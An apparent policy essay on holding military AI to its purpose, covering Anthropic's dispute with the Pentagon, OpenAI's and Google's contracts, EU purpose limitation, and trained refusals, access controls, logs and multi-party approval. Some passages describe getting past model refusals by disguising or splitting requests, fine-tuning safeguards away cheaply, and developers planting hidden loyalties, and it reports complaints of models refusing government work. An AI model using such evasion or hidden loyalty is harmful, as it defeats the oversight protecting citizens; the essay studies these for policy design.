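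Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without human control. On surveillance, Amodei wrote to Michael that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law did not address, the commercial data loophole being one example. As models improve, the first reason weakens, since testing could eventually show that a model makes fewer mistakes than a soldier, but the second grows stronger because a more capable model can infer more from the same records.

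The Pentagon also argued that a supplier able to alter its model is a risk. Michael warned in his assessment that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered that once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot see, change or switch it off, and that any new version has to pass the Pentagon's tests first. The government produced no evidence against this, and its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version.

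Hidden changes are a serious worry and resemble the hidden loyalties that Forethought describes. But as Lin pointed out, every AI supplier could make them. In the government's view, Anthropic was different because officials no longer trusted it. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

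### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic a risk, so the company sued in two courts. The law in the case before Judge Lin covers the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. On 27 August she ruled that this meant covert acts, which did not include openly refusing a contract term. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She struck down the designation under that law and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors. The government's lawyers had already conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's order.

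The second law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology to deny or disrupt its use. On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

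The majority decided that the law requires no bad motive, since "manipulate" can mean to control skilfully and "deny" can mean to decline. It considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in the case. The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, because it thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential and not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

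The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" explains part of the disagreement, but the two courts also interpreted the same events differently. Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control, a health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. In another incident, an Anthropic executive talking to a software vendor reportedly questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and Lin gave the incident little weight. The appeals court thought it had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*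 (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the 2018 law against "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. Courthouse News reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon finds unreasonable is a security risk. If she is right about the consequences, a supplier that enforces its limits is easier to exclude than one that can't or won't.

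On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic stands in the meantime. Lin, though, cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using the company's Mythos model in the spring.

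Neither court held that the Pentagon must accept Anthropic's limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would therefore protect suppliers from punishment for insisting on a limit, but would not oblige the government to buy from them.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump banned Anthropic, and announced three "red lines". Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* observed that the first two, on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, looked just like the demands that had caused Anthropic's deal to fail.

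The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) helps to explain why the Pentagon accepted the company's limits. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", and most of the limits refer to existing law and policy. For example, the first version banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the surveillance laws and orders listed just before. Anthropic wanted limits that applied even where the law set none. In a memo to his staff, Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed OpenAI's protections as "safety theater".

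Critics also found the first version too vague. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, admitted that it "left legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*. On 2 March OpenAI published an additional term that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with purchased personal data. The two sides had reportedly not yet signed it the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

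The new term is in some ways stronger than Anthropic's, because it doesn't require the surveillance to be "mass" and it names purchased data. But it opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it forbids only what the law already forbids. OpenAI could reply that mentioning purchased data would then be pointless, since agencies believe they can lawfully buy it. Nobody knows which reading a court would prefer.

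The weapons term has a similar weakness. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI maintains that the contract locks in the rules in force when it was signed. The published language cites the Pentagon's weapons directive by date, but it cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act only as the act of 1978, which Congress has amended many times. Nothing in the published language excludes later changes to the law.

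OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the system. Its models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices. The company operates its own safety software, including classifiers (programs that flag forbidden requests), and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. Anthropic had no such controls and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude. Lin describes its limits as purely contractual. The Pentagon punished Anthropic over a power to interfere that it turned out not to have, then signed with OpenAI, which kept much more of that power.

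The public knows the terms of Google's April 2026 classified agreement with the Pentagon only from press reports. These reports describe an any-lawful-use deal in which both sides agree the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, but Google has no right to veto lawful operations. Toh and Mullins write that the deals with other companies appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses their models.

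| | Anthropic's former terms | OpenAI | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" | Should not be used for mass surveillance |
| Who interprets the limit | Disputed; Anthropic expected officials to ask for exceptions | Unclear; the terms rely on laws that government lawyers interpret first | Probably the government, as Google has no veto |
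| Who can check | Only the government | The government, and OpenAI through its software and cleared staff | Not public |
| What happens on breach | Anthropic could refuse new models but not switch off old ones | OpenAI could end the contract | Not public |

### Why contract limits hold or fail

A government that dislikes one company's limits can look for another supplier. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military imagery, after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir took over the work, and the military now uses the resulting system to choose targets. Eight companies have deals to run AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of refusing a particular use, the chance that all eight would refuse would be about 17 per cent.

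AI suppliers' decisions partly depend on one another. OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, and if such employees persuaded their own companies to insist on the same limits, the Pentagon would have few other suppliers to choose from. Punishing one supplier discourages the others from insisting on limits, because it shows them what a refusal may cost. Anthropic told Lin that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

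Replacing a supplier also takes time. Hegseth allowed six months to remove Claude, and Toh and Mullins wrote in October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. In Coyne and Hall's terms, a contract limit adds the cost of switching suppliers to the cost of using a model at home. That may stop a programme that officials only mildly want, but the cost of switching falls as rival models become more alike.

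Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee military AI, so that a few companies no longer have so much influence over how America fights. This would answer the Pentagon's complaint about private vetoes, but it would also remove the only party outside the government that can refuse.

Much of what a contract prevents depends on its wording. Suppose an agency buys the location records of two million phones in an American city and has a model search them for 40 suspected foreign agents. This is *mass* surveillance if one counts the two million people whose records the model reads, but not if one counts only the 40 whose names reach an analyst. Officials could deny that they were *intentionally* watching Americans, since they were looking for foreigners, much as agencies describe the collection of Americans' messages under Section 702 as incidental. They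 could also call the search *lawful*, as they do the purchase of the records. OpenAI's term on purchased data would make the search harder to defend, but a lawyer could still try to defend it.

Even a clear term is hard to enforce if nobody outside the government can see a breach. OpenAI's classifiers can examine a request, but a request to find which phones visited a building looks much the same whether the building is a militia's safe house in Baghdad or a union hall in Chicago. The company's engineers with security clearances may know more about the context, but they could go to prison for telling the public about a classified programme, and they would be reporting on their employer's customer. OpenAI's former head of geopolitics, Sarah Shoker, told TechRadar that "layers of opacity" would severely limit what outsiders can learn about military AI.

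Contracts are also much easier to change than laws. Congress had to vote to loosen FISA's purpose test, whereas a company and an agency can amend a classified contract without telling anyone. Within three days of its first statement, OpenAI announced changes to its terms that tightened the limits, but the next changes could loosen them. For example, the Pentagon has agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use OpenAI's services under the present deal. OpenAI says they would need a new agreement, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a follow-on modification to our contract", according to Townhall, which sounds easier to get.

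If the government breaks a term, the supplier has few good options. American courts generally award a contractor money when the government breaches a contract, and seldom order the government to keep its promise. The people under surveillance did not sign the contract, so they would probably struggle to enforce it even if they found out about the breach. A supplier could end the contract, as OpenAI says it would be entitled to do, but it could then no longer see how the government uses its technology. Leaving may not be simple either. When Trump banned Anthropic, he threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the six-month transition.

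Because Anthropic's limits were in the contract, the Pentagon had to ask the company to remove them, and the public learned about the request. Courts, newspapers and rival companies' employees then argued about using AI for domestic surveillance before any known programme of that kind had begun, whereas the argument over MINARET and SHAMROCK came only after years of spying. Criticism of OpenAI's deal also led to a new term on purchased data. But under an any-lawful-use clause, officials who want to use a model against Americans need only decide that the law allows it, and they have no reason to ask the supplier first. Hegseth's January order requires such a clause in every new contract.

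## Holding a capability to its purpose by regulation and design

Unlike a contract, a law can bind every agency and supplier in a country. The European Union has gone unusually far in passing laws that limit what a capability may be used for, and its asylum fingerprint database shows how well such limits last.

### Purpose limitation and an asylum database

Purpose limitation is the rule that an organisation may use data only for the purpose it collected the data for. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) explains that the rule has two parts in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. An organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and it must not later process the data in a way incompatible with those purposes. A hospital that collects addresses to send out appointments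 could use them to tell patients that a clinic has moved, but could not sell them to an insurer. The rule has exceptions, such as for consent and scientific research, and lawmakers can add a purpose by passing a new law.

Eurodac is a database of fingerprints from asylum seekers and people caught crossing the EU's borders irregularly. It has run since January 2003, according to the think tank EPC (2025), and its original purpose was to help governments work out which country should handle an asylum claim. If a man gives his fingerprints in Greece and later applies in Germany, German officials can see from the match that Greece may be responsible for his claim.

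The founding law contained safeguards against other uses. The European Commission proposed police access in 2009, but dropped the proposal the next year so that the rest of its reform could pass faster. It revived the proposal in 2012 as part of what it called a "balanced deal" on asylum, according to a memorandum reproduced by EU Monitor.

Peter Hustinx, then the EU's data protection supervisor, objected that officials should not put data to a new and harmful use "just because the data has already been collected". Coyne and Hall explain this kind of reuse by its lower cost, which Hustinx did not accept as a justification. In EDPS's *EURODAC* (2012), his office also pointed out that a fingerprint at a crime scene could now identify an asylum seeker but not most other people, whose prints were in no such database. He thought the Commission had not shown that the police needed access to the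 asylum seekers' prints.

Lawmakers still gave police access to Eurodac in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 603/2013* (2013), but they admitted that this was "a change of the original purpose" and attached strict conditions. Police could search the database only in specific cases of terrorism or other serious crime, and only after other fingerprint databases had failed to identify the person. A separate verifying authority had to check each request, although it could belong to the same organisation as the police who made it. In urgent cases, it could check the request after the search.

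The next version loosened these conditions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024) describes police access more gently, as "a further development to the original purpose", and calls for "broader and simpler access". A match in another database no longer prevents a search of Eurodac. Police can search by name as well as by fingerprint. Officials now collect facial images, and the minimum age for taking data has fallen from 14 to six. These rules began to apply in June 2026, although Biometric Update's *Eurodac rollout exposes uneven readiness across EU* found that some countries were better prepared than others.

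Purpose limitation slowed this function creep and forced lawmakers to justify each step in public, but it did not stop it. The requirement to erase people's records once they become citizens of an EU country has lasted better, and appears in both the 2013 and 2024 laws. The police therefore cannot use Eurodac to search the citizen population, and to that extent a system built for foreigners has not been extended to citizens. In the United States, too, limits on collecting data have outlasted limits on what it can be used for.

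### When military AI is used for policing

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and places duties on the suppliers and users of "high-risk" systems, including many that police use. It doesn't apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*).

Recital 24 of the Act addresses something very close to the boomerang effect. (A recital is an explanatory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law but is not binding by itself.) According to the text published by the Council of the EU, a military system comes under the Act if police use it, even temporarily, and the police must make sure that it complies. If a company sells one system for both war and policing, the company must make sure that the system complies. A civilian system is exempt when an army uses it.

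The Act allows police to use military AI, but for the most part holds it to the same requirements as any other high-risk police system, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements could still deter some transfers, because they make it harder to adapt a system whose military developers may have kept its workings secret.

A government could avoid these duties by describing domestic surveillance as national security. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou explains in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that EU law defines national security and public security in much the same terms. The EU's highest court separates them mainly by how serious and immediate the threat is. A minister who called a protest movement a serious threat to the state could therefore claim the exemption, at least until a court disagreed. But the EU's highest court has held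 that governments cannot escape EU law by citing national security when they involve private companies. If an agency got protesters' messages from a phone company, data protection law could still apply.

Most of the relevant duties are not yet in force. The rules for high-risk police systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards were not ready. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will follow on 2 August 2028. Systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, although the original Act gave that date only for systems already in use when the rules began. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, so a police force that borrowed a military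 system today would have to respect them, but it would not have to meet most of the other duties for at least another year.

### Giving a trained model a purpose

The GDPR protects personal data, and the AI Act mainly regulates particular uses of AI. A trained model itself can fall outside both. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) gives the example of hospital researchers who train a model to detect depression from patients' voices. The patients agree because they want to improve treatment. An insurer then buys the model and uses it on recorded calls from insurance applicants. If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not restrict its sale. The GDPR does cover its use on the applicants, but they may have to consent to that use to get insurance.

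Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would let people train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. This limit would bind everyone who later obtained the model. Before training it, a developer would have to assess how others might misuse it. If any of those uses were high-risk, the developer would have to register the model in a public database. A supervisory authority could then forbid the developer from publishing the model and require "hosted access", which lets outsiders send requests to a model without getting a copy.

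The proposal suits a narrow model better than a frontier one. If an army trained a model only on intercepted radio messages, the model's purpose would be fairly clear, and a rule against giving it to the police would be easy to state. Frontier models learn from text that millions of people wrote for many reasons, and a developer could register the purpose as "general assistance", which would exclude almost nothing. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also wrote with hospitals and insurers in mind, and governments would probably exempt their armies from any such law. Hosted access is the part of the proposal most useful for military AI, because whoever runs the model can still see requests and refuse them.

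### Rules trained into the model

Developers can also train a model to refuse certain tasks, whoever asks. Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues proposed one version of this in *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article in the *Fordham Law Review*. They want AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to refuse illegal actions even when these would benefit the person giving the orders, and they think this matters especially in government. Their argument draws on the law for human agents, according to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025). An employee who breaks the law for an employer is still responsible, which makes it harder for employers to profit from crimes they delegate. Without a similar limit on AI, an official could delegate the crime to software instead.

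The developer trains this rule into the model, but elected lawmakers write the laws that the model follows. A legislature could also require law-following models wherever the government uses AI for serious decisions. But the model inherits every gap in the law. If an agency may lawfully buy the location records of a whole city, a law-following model will analyse them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes more broadly that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful when an AI system does them at great speed or scale. It adds that much of the law depends on intent, which is hard to apply to a machine.

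Some developers' own rules go beyond the law. In January 2026 Anthropic published a "constitution", a document it uses to train its Claude models. One of the few things it says Claude should never do is help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Claude is supposed to refuse even if Anthropic asks, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people are gaining it by fair means, whether courts and elections can still check them, and whether they are acting openly. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the *Model Spec*, also rule out uses such as persecution and mass surveillance.

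The rule in Anthropic's constitution against helping with power grabs is an attempt to give a model something like the French conscripts' reluctance to help the generals in 1961. It could lead a model to refuse to help with a lawful power grab, which a model that only followed the law would not refuse. But the rule is about extreme cases, and a self-coup may consist of many small tasks that each look ordinary. Anthropic also wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and acknowledges in it that some specialised models may not fit it. The company said in 2025 that Claude Gov, its national security version, refuses less often when it handles classified material.

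Anyone who can retrain a model can remove either kind of rule. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues stripped the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. A developer can screen this kind of training on its own computers, but not on a copy that an agency controls. Clever wording may also get past the rules, as it did in some of Hussain's tests of ChatGPT. Refusals sometimes stop government users, and the Pentagon complained about this in its case against Anthropic. But nobody has published a test of how a model behaves when an agency quietly redirects it from a foreign target to a domestic one.

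### Controls around the model

**Separate versions and access.** An agency can run a different copy of a model for each approved use and connect each copy only to the data it needs. The copy that analyses a foreign army's messages would then have no connection to domestic phone records. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends something similar for AI companies' own use of their most advanced systems, with access based on what each person needs and perhaps on security clearance. In a government, the agency would normally set these limits, and its administrators could remove them in minutes. Such controls can block forbidden searches, but they don't show whether a permitted search is justified. The best evidence that they work is the steep fall in the FBI's searches for Americans after it changed its software.

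**Logs open to an outside body.** The system could record who made each request, what data the model read and what it produced, and an inspector or court outside the agency could read the record. To make the log hard to alter, engineers can give each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the code before it. If someone deletes an entry, the codes after it no longer match. The agency could recalculate those codes, so the outside body has to keep its own copy of the latest one. Web browsers have relied on related public logs since 2018 to expose false security certificates.

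Overseers cannot find a request in a log if the system never recorded it, which is how the FBI's filter searches were left out of the official count. Oversight also depends on the overseers keeping their jobs, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, in a single night.

**Approval by several parties.** A system can keep a new kind of data locked until several parties have each entered a digital key. Suppose the defence ministry, the justice ministry, a judge, an opposition member of the legislature and the supplier each hold one of five keys. If any three keys are enough, the two ministries need to persuade only one other party. If four are needed, any two parties can block access, such as the judge and the opposition member. If all five are needed, each party has a veto, including the supplier.

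When several people must approve the use of a capability, who appoints them matters more than how many there are. Five officials whom the same president can dismiss provide little more protection than one. Eurodac already has a second check in its verifying authority, but that authority may be part of the same organisation as the police, which is a weakness. Stix and colleagues propose two oversight bodies for AI companies, one to decide how a company may use its own advanced systems and one to monitor that use. Their framework borrows from the rules for dangerous germs and chemicals, and they describe it as a first prototype.

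### From a foreign army to a protest group

Suppose that a defence ministry has approved a model to analyse a foreign army's intercepted messages. An official gives it 40,000 messages from domestic protest groups and asks who organises the marches and which members might agree to inform on the others. The official could do this in three ways:

- *Openly*, by telling the model what the messages are.
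- *In disguise*, by removing place names and describing the protesters as a foreign militia.
- *With approval*, after a minister signs a secret order that adds the protesters to the system's purpose. The order might cite suspected foreign funding, much as President Johnson suspected foreign control of the anti-war movement.

| Measure | Open request | Disguised request | Approved by the minister |
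|---|---|---|---|
| Law-following model | Refuses if the search is clearly illegal | Probably misses it | Probably complies, unless the order is clearly illegal |
| Refusal to help seize power | May refuse, but one search may look minor | Probably misses it | May refuse, but the order makes the search look legitimate |
| Separate version and access | Blocks it, if officials cannot load other data | Blocks it, if officials cannot load other data | Misses it, because the ministry grants access |
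| Logs open to an outside body | Reveal it afterwards | Reveal it, if they record where the data came from | Reveal it, if the ministry cannot exempt the order |
| Approval by several parties | Blocks it only if new data needs their keys | Blocks it only if new data needs their keys | Blocks it, if enough independent parties refuse |

The model's refusals work best when the official is honest about the purpose of a request, which is when they are least needed. They are almost useless when the purpose is well disguised. The official could hide it without lying by splitting the job into parts that look harmless, asking the model to explain some slang, then to list who gives instructions, then to rank those people by influence.

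Access controls are better at stopping a disguised request because they depend on where the messages came from, not on what the official tells the model. They can still fail if foreign and domestic messages arrive through the same cable, as Americans' telegrams did in SHAMROCK. Once a minister has approved the change, only people outside the ministry can do much about it, and they need the logs to discover the order and the keys to block it.

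Using several measures together helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the two trained rules would miss half of all disguised requests. If their failures were independent, a quarter would get past both. But both rules rely on the same false description, so a disguise that gets past one will probably get past the other, and the share that gets past both could stay close to half. Adding an access control that checks the source of the data would probably help much more than training a third refusal rule.

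### Emergencies and the power of developers

A model usually cannot check what its operators tell it about the world. The conscripts of 1961 could hear de Gaulle on their own radios, but a model on a closed military network receives only the news its operators supply. The operators could tell it that parliament had dissolved itself, or that the people at the gates were foreign soldiers. Engineers could digitally sign the data from each source, so that the model could verify whether a message came from a foreign radio or a domestic phone. The model would then depend on whoever controlled the signing keys, which is another reason to keep some of them outside the agency.

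Refusals can also do harm. If a foreign state had placed bombers in a protest group, people could die because a model refused to read the group's messages. During a coup, a model that refused to help either side might leave an elected government without the systems it needed to defend itself. Eurodac's rules address emergencies by letting officials search first and verify afterwards. An AI system could do the same, with emergency access that ended after a day or two unless outside approvers renewed it.

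But a president attempting a self-coup would also declare an emergency, and South Korea's martial law lasted only about six hours. Emergency access is therefore safer for searches than for weapons, because a court can punish an unjustified search later but may be unable to reopen a parliament that armed drones have already closed.

Developers could also gain power over governments. A rule that a company trains into its model may apply in every ministry that uses the model, even though no voter chose the rule and few officials understand it. The company could secretly exempt itself, making the model covertly loyal to its executives, which is the kind of hidden loyalty Forethought fears. Published rules help, and Anthropic's rules cover requests from Anthropic itself, but outsiders would have to test the model to know whether the company had followed them.

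A government would have a better claim to set such limits if lawmakers required every supplier to refuse the same uses. This would meet the Pentagon's objection to private vetoes, because elected representatives would make the rule. It would also protect suppliers, because the Pentagon would have no reason to exclude one company over limits that every company had to set. A later Congress could still loosen the rule.
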